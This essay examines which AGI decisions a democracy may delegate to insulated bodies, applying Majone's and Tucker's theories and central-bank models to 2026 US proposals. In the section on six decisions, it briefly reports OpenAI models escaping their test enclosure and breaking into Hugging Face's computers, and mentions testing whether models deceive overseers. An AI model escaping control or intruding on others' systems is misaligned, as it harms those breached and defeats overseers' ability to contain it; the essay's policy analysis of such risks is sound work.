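# Which decisions about AGI may a democracy delegate to bodies that voters cannot remove?

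## What is a non-majoritarian body, and what would an AGI authority decide?

Every modern democracy gives some public power to unelected people whom voters cannot dismiss. Central bankers set interest rates, judges strike down laws, and competition officials block mergers that ministers would have approved. Political scientists call their institutions non-majoritarian bodies because no majority of voters or legislators directs their daily work. In 2026, American legislators, a Senate candidate and the head of an AI company proposed new institutions with power over the most advanced artificial intelligence, and some of these would be similarly insulated from voters.

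Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist, and Paul Tucker, a former central banker, have done much of the work on when a democracy may delegate decisions to bodies that voters cannot remove. They developed their theory around money, markets and utilities. Governing artificial general intelligence (AGI) involves quite different decisions, and a body fit to take one may be unfit to take another, so we need to separate them before applying the theory.

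### Public power outside the electoral chain

Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, define a non-majoritarian body as one that holds some specialised public authority, separate from that of other institutions, and is neither directly elected by voters nor directly managed by elected officials. Whether elected officials directly manage a body usually decides whether it qualifies. A tax office that takes orders from a finance minister falls outside the definition, however expert its staff. A telecoms regulator with formal ties to a ministry can qualify if it is more than an office of that ministry. They define delegation as a decision in public law that moves policy-making authority from elected politicians, or from the departments they manage, to a non-majoritarian body.

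The textbook case of a non-majoritarian body is an independent central bank, which sets interest rates itself. Where a finance ministry controls rates, the cabinet has the last word. Britain gave the Bank of England this independence almost overnight in 1997, although the Labour government had not pledged to do so in its election manifesto. A constitutional court can annul laws passed by an elected parliament, and politicians who disagree with its reading of the constitution often have to amend the constitution to override it. A competition authority has lesser powers, such as approving certain mergers and fining firms for anti-competitive conduct. Politicians also have more control over it, since they vote on its budget every year and can reverse its decisions by ordinary statute or sometimes by ministerial order.

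Thatcher and Stone Sweet compare these bodies by their "zone of discretion", which is the powers that politicians have granted minus the instruments they keep for constraining the body or annulling its decisions. Neither can be quantified, but both need to be considered. Constitutional courts and central banks have the widest zones. The legal position can mislead, however. Germany's Federal Cartel Office became much more independent than its statute would suggest, and British governments that had expected their competition authorities to be largely symbolic ended up with powerful ones.

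A single institution can also have a narrow zone for one task and a wide zone for another. When the European Commission acts under ordinary EU legislation, the EU's legislators can undo some of its acts. When it enforces the treaty's competition rules, only the EU courts or a revision of the treaty can reverse it. The same could be true of an AGI authority, meaning a public body with binding power over the training, deployment or sharing of AGI. No such body exists, and it makes little sense to ask whether one would be legitimate as a whole before asking what it would decide.

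### What insulation consists of

Insulation is the set of legal protections that keep elected officials from steering a body day to day. Each device closes a particular route of influence:

- Fixed terms, above all long and staggered ones, stop an incoming government from replacing a whole board after an election.
- Limits on removal stop politicians from dismissing an official for an unwelcome decision, or from threatening to do so beforehand.
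- An income of its own, from fees or a levy, stops a legislature from starving the body into compliance.
- A ban on instructions stops a minister from dictating the result in a particular case.
- Limits on reversal stop politicians from letting the body decide and then undoing the decision when it displeases them.
- Shared appointment, in which several parties must agree on a nominee, stops any one of them from filling the board with its friends.

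Few bodies have all of these devices, and designers combine them according to the pressure they want to guard against. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, proposes an AI regulator whose board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and whom only the board itself could remove. A levy on companies that supply computing power would fund the regulator, with a statutory floor to prevent underfunding and a ceiling to keep it from growing without check.

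### Lawful, accepted, justified

People who argue about these bodies often confuse three questions. One is whether a delegation is lawful, which depends on a country's constitution and statutes. British governments face few legal constraints on creating or reshaping such bodies, which is why the Bank of England could change status so fast. American law is more restrictive. Thomas explains that under the private nondelegation doctrine, rules written by a private industry body cannot take effect until a government agency approves them.

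We can learn whether people accept a delegation by surveying them and observing how the losers behave. But what causes people to accept a delegation can be something that doesn't justify it. Thatcher and Stone Sweet describe how economists, lawyers, bankers and other professionals helped make delegation part of the accepted idea of "good governance", and gained power and influence as the idea spread. These professionals may have been right to advocate delegation, but their success is not evidence that they were.

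A delegation is justified if citizens have good reasons to accept the decisions of officials they cannot remove, including decisions that go against them. Suppose a legislature lawfully gave five engineers the final say over the release of every powerful AI system, and polls showed strong support. The arrangement could still be wrong, for instance because the engineers would be deciding whose livelihoods to put at risk without having to answer for it. Conversely, a country's constitution may forbid an arrangement that would be defensible in principle. The subject here is justification, so law and public opinion matter only where they limit what a legislature can do or bear on whether it should.

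### AGI, and why its definition matters to the decider

AGI means, roughly, an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, but the definition is disputed. Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026) compares the system with a typical human, on any subject. *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), from the campaign group ControlAI, is stricter, requiring a system that can do any intellectual task a human can. On the day OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Superintelligence usually means a system beyond AGI, one that surpasses human reasoning rather than equalling it.

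These differences matter legally. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar of their bill, applied the ban to systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which would have included AGI. Press accounts of the bill as unveiled three weeks later, including the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), describe the test as whether a system "exceeds" human ability. A company that built a machine exactly as capable as a person would break the law under the earlier wording but might not under the later one. Anyone with authority to interpret the definition therefore has a large say in what the ban forbids.

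Drafters avoid part of the difficulty by regulating frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, and identifying them by the number of arithmetical operations used in training. The Sanders–Casar bill sets the threshold for advanced AI at 10²⁵ operations, and the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill, sets it ten times higher. Thomas points out that this count measures the scale of training, not what the model can do, so somebody has to keep adjusting the threshold. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a cabinet secretary would do that every year.

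### Six decisions

Before anyone can call a model too dangerous, someone must set the acceptable level of risk. The FRONTIER Act makes part of this choice. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes materially to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as an attack with a biological weapon or the model's escape from its developer's control. Precautions are acceptable when they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. The bill leaves open how many expected deaths a given benefit is worth, so whoever applies the test must decide. Abdul El-Sayed, the Michigan Democrat whose plan appears below, rejects this weighing and wants development to stop until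 safeguards ensure the elimination of "all risks to human safety". Engineers cannot settle the disagreement between these standards by measuring risk more carefully.

Testing a model is closer to measurement. Testers try to find out whether the model can help to make a pathogen, break into a computer network or deceive the people overseeing it. Their findings have margins of error and don't by themselves permit or forbid anything. El-Sayed would make action automatic when testing finds danger. Whoever decides beforehand which results count as danger would then be making the real choice.

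An authority deciding whether to permit a training run has to rely on a forecast of what the run will produce, since no one can yet test the finished system. When it decides whether to permit deployment, it can consult test results. Either decision can keep a dangerous system from the public, but a model can cause harm before it is released. OpenAI's models were still being tested when they escaped their enclosure and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, an incident the company made public in July 2026, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Because of the risk before release, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors treat a developer's internal use of a model as something for the government to restrict separately from development and deployment.

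Allocating access means deciding who may use a model, with which capabilities, in what order and at what price. The United States has already made one such decision hastily. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the company considered the controls disproportionate to the safety problem. Informal negotiations ended the controls. The sponsors of the proposals described below present them mainly as protection against danger and say much less about who should get access first once a model is safe enough to use.

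Sharing with other states covers the models themselves, the knowledge of how to build them, and the chips they run on. The Commerce Department currently makes the decisions about chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites licensing records showing that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. Members of both parties in Congress now want to write tighter limits into the annual defence bill, which would take some of that choice back from the department.

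These decisions depend on one another. If a legislature gives a body the power to stop training runs but does not set the acceptable level of risk, the body will set that level itself every time it lets a run go ahead.

### Who would decide under the American proposals of 2026

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would have Congress itself ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is staffed and has written safety rules. Developers would then submit plans to the department before building a model and obtain its approval before public release, with a board of experts advising, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A cabinet secretary, whom the president chooses and can dismiss, would make the decisions, so the department would not be a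 non-majoritarian body by Thatcher and Stone Sweet's definition. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reports that both versions of the bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, have gone to committee but no further.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed in July, would let development continue but allow the Commerce Secretary to suspend it in an emergency. After making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use for 90 days, and could renew the halt only with a new finding. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. Developers could challenge an order at a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify it, and then in federal court. Government-licensed private assessors would monitor the largest developers and report any imminent danger to the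 Secretary within 72 hours.

El-Sayed's plan, *AI Under Control* (Abdul for U.S. Senate, 2026), is a campaign platform and not yet a bill, though he won his seat in November. He proposes a "Cabinet-Level, Independent AI Safety Agency" that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order a pause or a shutdown. Industry fees would fund it, and a scientific board chosen outside the agency would manage its governance. "Cabinet-level" and "independent" conflict if independence means protection from dismissal, since cabinet members serve at the president's pleasure. They are compatible if it means only that the agency sits outside the existing departments. Whether the president could dismiss the agency's leaders would depend on which meaning El-Sayed wrote into law.

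The remaining proposal is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that is funded by brokerage firms and writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a similar AI standards body, funded by industry, in which independent technical experts would review models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan for a watchdog that would report to the SEC. By late July the plan had reached the White House chief of staff, but the watchdog's powers were still vague. In Thomas's more detailed version, models would have to pass the body's safety tests before deployment, and a developer could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a court.

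| Proposal | Who would decide | Tie to elected officials |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Secretary of a new AI department | President appoints and can dismiss; Congress fixes the ban itself |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary, by temporary order | President appoints and can dismiss; courts review each contested order |
| El-Sayed's plan | A new safety agency | Cabinet rank, with an outside scientific board and income from fees |
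| FINRA-style watchdog | Board of a private body | A government agency supervises; in Thomas's version it cannot remove board members |

Apart from how strict they are, the proposals differ mainly in the number and strength of the links between the decider and the voters. Strictness does not explain who gets to decide. El-Sayed builds expressly on the Sanders–Casar bill and shares its pause and its ban, but he gives the agency its own income and an outside board. The FRONTIER Act and the FINRA plan both allow development to continue and rely on expert assessors from outside government, yet the FRONTIER Act gives a member of the cabinet the final say in an emergency, while the FINRA plan would leave most rules to a board.

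None of them is close to becoming law. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and any bill that the old Congress hasn't passed will lapse when the new one meets in January 2027. Lau and colleagues relay a report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models but says the scope and timing of those rules are uncertain while a Republican holds the White House.

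American law has made it harder to set up the kind of body in the middle of the table. Thomas argues that since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so lasting independence has to come from a private board. Thatcher and Stone Sweet's account of delegation allows for giving public authority to private bodies, but this moves decisions closer to the companies as well as further from politicians. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and Thomas would likewise give independent governors a majority of only two or three.

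## Why would a democracy give power to people whom voters cannot remove?

Politicians who set up an insulated body give up power and may later have to live with decisions they dislike. Thatcher and Stone Sweet list four common reasons for doing so. Politicians want specialists' knowledge. They want to save the time it takes to write and update detailed rules. They want somebody else to take the blame for unpopular policies. And they want people to believe their promises, which is difficult while they remain free to break them.

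### Expertise, time and blame

Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, argues that the need for credible promises is probably the main reason democracies give such bodies power today. A need for expertise doesn't explain why politicians would make specialists hard to remove, because a government can employ experts and still be free to dismiss them. Elected politicians write very detailed tax law, and ministries and parliamentary committees hire consultants or keep experts on staff. The Sanders–Casar bill would similarly give a cabinet secretary a board of expert advisers.

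A better explanation is that delegating saves legislators time. They find it harder to agree as a bill becomes more specific, because the details reveal who will lose and who will benefit, and the time they spend refining one law is time they cannot spend on others. Leaving the details to an agency also lets them disguise their responsibility for the results. However, vague delegation leaves legislators unsure what rules they will get, so cautious ones should prefer to delegate narrowly. Majone grants that both explanations have merit, but his main objection is that neither explains why European governments seldom created independent bodies in earlier decades and did so readily by the 1990s.

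On his account, governments came to depend more on being believed. A government can, with difficulty, force its own citizens to comply with a policy that they expect it to abandon, but it cannot force foreign governments or investors to do so. Newer kinds of regulation work only if thousands of organisations and millions of people adjust their behaviour and expectations. When European governments privatised their utilities, they needed private owners to keep investing in pipes and cables that had no other use.

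This argument about timing is also a problem for Majone's explanation. Thatcher and Stone Sweet observe that governments had credibility problems in monetary policy and regulation well before the 1980s and rarely dealt with them by delegating. Germany had at least a semi-independent central bank and a competition authority in the 1950s, while other countries waited until the late 1980s or the 1990s. Some of the later countries copied their neighbours, and the Maastricht Treaty made an independent central bank a condition of joining the single currency. Majone's argument is therefore more convincing as an account of what independence is good for than of why it spread, though its benefits matter more than its history when deciding whether a delegation is justified.

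### Why people may not believe a sincere promise

A policy is time-inconsistent when the best plan to announce is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* gives the example of kidnapping. Paying the ransom may be the best choice in any one case, but a government known to pay will face more kidnappings. It would do better if it could not pay and kidnappers knew this.

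Utilities have the same problem. Once a company has laid its pipes, politicians can win votes by holding its prices below its long-run average costs, and a company that foresees this will invest too little. Majone cites economic historians who explain early American utility commissions this way. Cities had regulated utilities throughout the nineteenth century and could not commit to stable rules. Between 1907 and 1922, nearly thirty states created commissions that took over this regulation from the cities.

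The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott published the classic analysis of the problem in 1977. As Gilardi (2007), in *The Same, But Different*, explains, a government is dealing with people who can anticipate its change of mind and will act on what they anticipate. Robert Barro and David Gordon applied the idea to inflation in 1983, and a simple version of their model shows how it works. Suppose that voters and their government share the same aims, and that their loss is

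L = ½π² + ½λ(y − k)²

Here π is inflation in per cent, and y is the output gap, which is how far output is above its normal level. They want a gap of k, and λ is the weight they put on output relative to inflation. Output rises only when inflation is higher than people expected when they agreed on wages. Each extra point of inflation above that expected rate, πᵉ, adds one point of output, so y = π − πᵉ. In this example, λ = 0.5 and k = 4.

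If the government promises zero inflation, people believe it, and the government keeps its promise, output stays normal and the loss is ½ × 0.5 × 4² = 4. But once people have agreed on wages, the government can lower the loss by breaking its promise. Its best choice is π = λ(πᵉ + k)/(1 + λ), which is 1.33% when people expect zero. Output then also rises by 1.33%, and the loss falls to 2.67.

Workers and firms can do the same calculation. If they come to expect 1.33% inflation, the government's best choice rises to 1.78%, and if they expect that, it rises again. Inflation stops rising at π = λk = 2%, where a further surprise would do more harm through inflation than good through output. Output is then back to normal and the loss is 6. If the government unexpectedly delivers zero inflation when people expect 2%, output falls 2% below normal and the loss rises to 9.

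The government in this example wants exactly what its voters want and is not trying to win an election. Everyone is worse off only because nothing binds it to its promise. But a government content with normal output would have k = 0, choose zero inflation and need no outside help.

### A central banker who dislikes inflation more than voters do

In a 1985 paper, Kenneth Rogoff proposed solving this problem by giving the decision to a central banker who is more "conservative" than the public, meaning more averse to inflation. If the banker's λ is 0.1, inflation settles at 0.1 × 4 = 0.4%, by the same reasoning as before. Voters still judge the result by their own λ of 0.5, so society's loss is ½ × 0.4² + 4 = 4.08, almost as low as it would be if the government could keep its promise.

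| Who decides, and how | Inflation | Output gap | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government keeps a believed promise of zero | 0% | 0 | 4 |
| Government breaks a believed promise of zero | 1.33% | 1.33% | 2.67 |
| Government decides freely, and people expect it to | 2% | 0 | 6 |
| Conservative banker with λ = 0.1 | 0.4% | 0 | 4.08 |

If there were no shocks to the economy, the best banker on these figures would be one who cared nothing for output, since λ = 0 brings inflation down to zero. But shocks can hit after people have formed their expectations, and Bo's *Supermajority voting rules* describes Rogoff's banker as a way to balance commitment against the flexibility to respond to them. Suppose a shock would cut output by 3%. An official with the voters' own preferences would allow one more point of inflation, which would limit the fall to 2%. The banker with λ = 0.1 would allow only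 0.27 points more, and output would fall by 2.73%. A banker with λ = 0 would allow no extra inflation, and output would fall by the full 3%.

If such shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of more than about 1.4 points, voters do better with the banker at 0.1 than with one who ignores output. Above about 6.6 points, which would mean a very turbulent economy, they would do better to leave the decision with the government and accept the inflation, because the drawbacks of a commitment grow as the world becomes less predictable.

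A 1996 Bank of England paper, *Independence and accountability*, compares Rogoff's solution of appointing a conservative central banker with two alternatives, fixed rules that ignore circumstances and the economist Carl Walsh's idea of a performance contract for the central banker. It also ranks countries by how accountable their central banks were. In some countries, accountability and transparency seem to have partly replaced independence, so a government may be able to gain some credibility while giving up less control.

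### Do independent central banks have lower inflation?

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that inflation was lower where central banks were more independent, and Gilardi reports that most empirical studies have found the same relationship. He takes this as a sign that delegation succeeds in binding governments in advance.

But low inflation and central bank independence could go together even if independence made no difference, because a public that hates inflation will tend to elect politicians who keep it low and will also welcome an independent central bank. The political scientist Kathleen McNamara, whose work Thatcher and Stone Sweet summarise, doubts the commitment story for related reasons. Western European governments made their central banks independent in the 1990s, when inflation was already very low. Independent banks have not always brought lower inflation or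 higher growth, and elections have not always pushed inflation up.

Work by Philip Keefer and David Stasavage helps to distinguish between these explanations. According to Gilardi, they found that more central bank independence lowered inflation only in countries with relatively strong checks and balances. The commitment theory predicts this, because where one party can repeal the bank's independence whenever it likes, the bank's officials and everyone negotiating wages know it. The difference that checks and balances make is harder to explain by public dislike of inflation alone. Susanne Lohmann also found, consistent with the commitment theory, that the German Bundesbank was more sensitive to political pressure when the politicians whose consent was needed to curb its independence were closer to agreeing with one another.

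These results support the commitment theory but don't prove it, because countries with strong checks and balances differ from others in many ways. They also suggest that independence is worth little if a government can easily withdraw it. The European Central Bank's independence is very hard to withdraw. Majone (2000) points out in *The Credibility Crisis of Community Regulation* that, with minor exceptions, changing the bank's status requires a treaty amendment that every member state agrees to.

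Even a firmly independent central bank can make mistakes, because independence protects only against temptation. The Federal Reserve had its legal protections when American inflation reached a four-decade high after the pandemic. Katz and Miran (2024), in *Reform the Federal Reserve's Governance to Deliver Better Monetary Outcomes*, blame groupthink, excessively loose policy and the Fed's dismissal of early inflation as "transitory". They want board members to serve at the president's will and regional banks to have more power as a counterweight, but they agree that monetary policy should be free from short-term political pressure. They object mainly that officials did not have to answer for their errors. The inflation model leaves out this problem because its banker never makes a mistake.

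### Tying one's own hands, or a successor's

Majone's second reason why democratic promises lack credibility is that elected governments hold power only for a time, and a new majority can legitimately undo what the old one did. He treats this as part of the same commitment problem, but in the inflation example the government would be glad to be bound. A government that insulates a policy from its successor is binding its opponents, and the voters who elect those opponents may well want the policy changed.

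Gilardi compared the formal independence of central banks and regulatory agencies in Western Europe. Regulators were more independent where the government was more likely to lose office to a coalition with different preferences, as one would expect if ministers were protecting their policies. For central banks he found the reverse. Central banks were also more independent in countries with many veto players, meaning the parties or institutions that must agree before policy can change, while regulators were more independent in countries with few. Gilardi thinks existing theories of delegation cannot explain these patterns.

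Strong insulation is therefore not by itself evidence that a body reflects a promise voters would want their government to keep. Voters have good reason to accept a commitment that spares them an outcome they would all regret, but much less reason to accept one that mainly serves to keep their next vote from having an effect.

### Agents and trustees

In most delegation, a minister wants an official to do the work as she would, so she picks someone who shares her aims, which political scientists call the ally principle. If she cannot control the official closely beforehand, she checks the results more carefully afterwards. Gilardi explains that delegating to make a promise credible breaks both rules. Voters with a λ of 0.5 appoint a banker with a λ of 0.1 because they disagree, and if their government could correct the banker's decisions, the temptation to inflate would return.

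Majone (2001), in *Two Logics of Delegation*, separates delegation for efficiency from delegation for credibility. Politicians who want efficiency appoint an agent to save them work by carrying out their wishes, while those who want their promises believed appoint a trustee because the trustee will not simply do what they want. Alter (2008), in *Agents or Trustees?*, summarises Majone's reasoning that an official who had to follow the politician's directions could not make the politician's promise more credible, so it is best to choose someone whose values visibly differ from the politician's and then not interfere.

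Alter, who applies the idea to international courts, adds that politicians choose trustees for their personal or professional reputation and let them decide by their own best judgment or their profession's criteria. Trustees act for a beneficiary other than the politicians, and the politicians want to convince that beneficiary that its interests are safe. Trustees may accept punishment from politicians rather than damage the reputation that gives them their authority.

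Concern for their reputation can make officials independent even when the law does little to help. Members of the scientific committees at the European medicines agency represented national regulators and served renewable three-year terms, which gave them a reason to stay obedient. Majone reports that the committees nevertheless became more independent of national governments after the agency's creation, because members had an interest in building an international reputation for good scientific work. This motive has a drawback for democracy, since such experts seek the good opinion of other experts.

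If politicians treat agents and trustees differently, they should place fewer constraints on trustees. Franchino (2002), in *Efficiency or Credibility?*, tested this on 601 provisions of EU secondary legislation that concerned the European Commission's powers. To his surprise, constraints were generally more common when power was delegated for credibility. The exception was constraints that make it easier for national governments to control the Commission, which were more likely to accompany delegation for efficiency. This exception partly supports the distinction, because politicians may write strict rules for a trustee and still keep out of its individual decisions.

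The American independent commissions, as Majone described them in 1998, were free from politicians' orders but still bound by law. Presidents could not remove commissioners over policy disagreements. But Congress defined each commission's objectives and limited its powers, the commissions had to give reasons for their decisions, and courts checked that they had followed the statute.

Sponsors of an AGI authority who want only expert testing therefore need an agent. They would need a trustee only if governments would be tempted to break their own promises about safety. A trustee is also harder to justify democratically. Majone stresses that elected politicians can transfer their powers to an independent body but not their legitimacy, and he thinks this loss may sometimes be the greatest drawback of delegating. When an agent decides badly, voters can punish the minister who instructed it. No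 minister instructs a trustee, so voters need another reason to accept its decisions, and that reason must hold for the particular task.

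## Where does the theory draw the line between tasks that may and may not be delegated?

In his 1998 article, Majone argues that a body's procedures and results can together justify giving some tasks to officials whom voters cannot remove, but not the task of taking from some citizens to give to others. Tucker draws a similar line and adds further conditions.

### Procedures and results

Majone's procedural standards concern how a body gets and uses its power. An elected legislature must create the body by a statute that defines its powers and objectives, and elected officials must appoint its leaders. The body must follow formal rules, give reasons for its decisions and defend them in court if challenged. The duty to give reasons makes the other standards easier to enforce, because a judge who doesn't know why the body acted will struggle to tell whether it stayed within its statute.

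A body could do all this and still do its job badly, so Majone adds substantive standards. Its policy should be consistent, its staff should be good at solving problems, and it should protect people whose interests are widely spread and poorly organised, such as consumers. Above all, it should be accountable by results. This is possible only if the legislature has set a clear goal and outsiders can measure the outcome objectively. If a central bank has an inflation target of 2% and inflation reaches 6%, everyone can see that it has missed the target, even if they disagree about why.

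Many mandates are much vaguer. Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, gives the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which must protect public health with an "adequate margin of safety". The law doesn't define "adequate". The president has day-to-day influence over this agency, which gives its choices some democratic legitimacy. An insulated body with the same mandate would itself set the standard by which others judged its results.

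Results are also harder to judge when the objective is to prevent rare disasters. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* describes Tucker's suggestion that a law on financial stability could limit how often society should expect a crisis like that of 2008. Suppose the limit is one crisis in 50 years. A regulator that just meets it has about an 82% chance of going ten years without a crisis. A much laxer regulator that allows one every 20 years on average still has a 60% chance. After ten years without a crisis, the legislature would therefore have learned little about which kind of regulator it had and would need other evidence, such as how well banks would withstand a shock.

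### Gains for all and transfers between groups

Even a body that meets all these standards may not, in Majone's view, take every kind of decision. He separates questions of efficiency, where a good answer can leave everyone better off, from questions of redistribution, where some people gain because others lose. Suppose that a country consists of two groups of almost equal size, with northerners in a slight majority, and that four policies would change people's yearly incomes as follows:

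| Policy | Each northerner | Each southerner |
|---|---|---|
| A | +$500 | +$300 |
| B | +$300 | +$500 |
| C | +$600 | −$600 |
| D | +$1,000 | −$200 |

Compared with doing nothing, A and B are Pareto improvements, because they benefit some people and harm no one. Finding such policies is problem-solving, and both groups have a reason to accept the result even if they did not choose who found it. C is a pure transfer. No expert can prove to southerners that they ought to lose $600, and they would veto C if it needed everyone's agreement. Majone holds that only a majority can give the consent that a transfer requires. Southerners who lose a vote on C had votes that counted equally, and they can try to reverse the decision at the next election. They would have neither an equal vote nor that chance to reverse the decision if an insulated body imposed the loss.

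D raises the country's total income but leaves southerners worse off. Northerners could pay them $400 each, and both groups would then be better off. But an insulated body rarely has the power to tax one group and compensate another, so if it adopts D without the payments, southerners lose.

Majone also argues for keeping efficiency questions away from majorities. *Why There is a Democratic Deficit in the EU* (Follesdal and Hix, 2006) summarises his reason: a majority would choose policies close to its own short-term preferences, to the detriment of the minority and of the majority's own long-term interests. For example, northerners would gain more from C than from A, although C adds almost nothing to the country's income.

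Luppi and Parisi (2026) give this worry formal support in *The Efficiency Paradox of Majoritarian Democracy*, showing that simple majority voting on several issues fails to maximise total welfare because minorities systematically lose more than majorities gain. Trading votes does not make up for this loss. However, the remedies they discuss, such as requiring larger majorities or restricting how politicians bundle issues, can leave the decision with voters or their representatives. To justify insulating decisions from voters, Majone also has to show that unelected officials would do better than a legislature with improved voting rules.

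### Tucker's principles

Like Majone, Tucker does not think a need for expertise justifies insulating a body. He thinks a legislature may do so only after wide public debate and only if several conditions are met.

A task may be delegated only if society has settled preferences about its purpose. Tucker observes in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that nobody seriously campaigns for high inflation or more financial crises, but support for environmental policy is divided. The legislature must also be able to state a goal that outsiders can monitor. If it sets several goals, it should rank them, so that the body pursues a lower goal only as far as the higher ones allow. Politicians must struggle to commit credibly to the policy. The body must not have to make "big choices on distributional trade-offs or society's values", or choices that materially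 shift political power.

His condition on big choices covers more than the redistributive choices that Majone separates from questions of efficiency. For example, a ban on a medical procedure may leave no group poorer and still divide citizens over what is right. A regulator that could close newspapers would have great political power even if it never moved money from one group to another.

Tucker also asks whether the arrangement can work in practice. People must be confident that the body's instruments will achieve the goal, and there must be experts outside the body who can assess it. The legislature's committees must be able to oversee the body and, separately, to judge whether the policy regime is working. Society must be able to give officials enough prestige for their work that they will want to keep to their mandate.

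The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which Congress created in 2008, shows what goes wrong when a legislature ignores these conditions. A review of Tucker's book in The American Interest explains that the agency's single head was protected from dismissal and did not depend on Congress for money. The agency was supposed to extend home ownership, limit risk and protect financial stability. These goals conflict, and the choice between them greatly affects who gains and who loses. Congress avoided that choice by passing it to someone voters could not remove.

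For tasks that meet his conditions, Tucker has five precepts on how to design the body:

- The legislature sets out the body's purpose, objectives, powers and limits.
- A committee makes the decisions, with one vote for each member. Members serve long, staggered terms, and no single politician can fill the committee with allies.
- The body publishes the principles on which it will use its discretion.
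- It releases enough information for legislators to judge both its performance and the design of the regime.
- The law says beforehand what will happen if an emergency takes the body to the limits of its powers. Only elected politicians may extend them.

If politicians want the power to override the body, the statute must say so, and they must use it openly. Voters can then see who abandoned the commitment and punish them if they did it for short-term advantage. Tucker also limits when one body may have several missions.

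### Why Tucker would not delegate tax policy

*Is Government Too Political?*, a 1997 paper by the economist Alan Blinder, proposed extending the central-bank model to tax policy. Blinder had recently been vice chairman of the Federal Reserve and saw that the usual arguments for its independence also applied to other policies that require technical judgment and have long-term effects. Elected politicians make the main decisions about those policies.

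Tax policy even has a commitment problem like that of the utilities, because a government that promises low taxes on factories may be tempted to raise them after companies build the factories. If a commitment problem were enough to justify insulation, Blinder would have a good case.

Tucker replies that commitment problems occur in every part of government, so if they were enough to justify delegation, almost everything could be delegated. He would keep tax and social security with elected politicians because they involve big choices about distribution. He says citizens know instinctively that they do not want independent agencies to make such choices. But people may be willing to hand over decisions they ought to keep, or want to keep some they would do better to delegate, so their preferences don't settle what is legitimate.

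A better argument in the same essay is that voters can dismiss a failed government without losing faith in the system of government, but they cannot dismiss an independent agency. Tax decisions create losers even when officials make no mistakes. If an independent board set tax rates, the losers would have nobody to vote out and might come to resent the system itself.

A legislature could try to meet this objection by deciding how much revenue to raise and how much each income group should pay, and then asking experts to write the simplest tax code that would achieve this. This is much easier to defend than letting the experts set the rates as they see fit, because politicians would already have made the choices Tucker wants them to make.

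### Six delegation tests

Majone's standards and Tucker's principles overlap, and together they give six tests for deciding whether a legislature may give a task to an insulated body:

1. The purpose is settled. Citizens broadly agree, across parties and over time, on what the task is for.
2. The goal is clear and measurable. The legislature can state it in law, and outsiders can tell whether the body has achieved it.
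3. There is a commitment problem. Elected politicians would be tempted to break a promise that most citizens want them to keep.
4. The tools work. People have good reason to expect the body's instruments to achieve the goal, and outside experts can check its work.
5. No big political choice remains. The body does not have to make large decisions about who gains and who loses, choose between basic values, or shift political power.
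6. The body is answerable. A statute defines its powers, elected officials appoint its leaders, it gives reasons, courts can review its decisions, and the legislature can oversee it and change the regime.

According to Money and Banking, Tucker regards his conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient. A task with a serious commitment problem would therefore still not qualify for delegation if it required a big choice about values. The reviewer in The American Interest thinks that few tasks may meet such demanding conditions, and reads them as guidance for legislatures that will delegate anyway. Reformers could then use the conditions to find the delegations that are hardest to justify.

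An inflation target and income tax rates show how the tests work in easy cases:

| Test | Meeting an inflation target | Setting income tax rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Settled purpose | Yes, almost everyone wants stable prices | No, parties disagree about how much to tax and whom |
| 2. Clear, measurable goal | Yes, the published inflation rate | Only in part, since revenue is measurable but a fair share is not |
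| 3. Commitment problem | Yes | Yes, at least for taxes on investment |
| 4. Working tools | Yes, in normal conditions | Yes |
| 5. No big political choice | Yes, if politicians set the target | No |
| 6. Answerable body | Yes, with a suitable statute | Yes, with a suitable statute |

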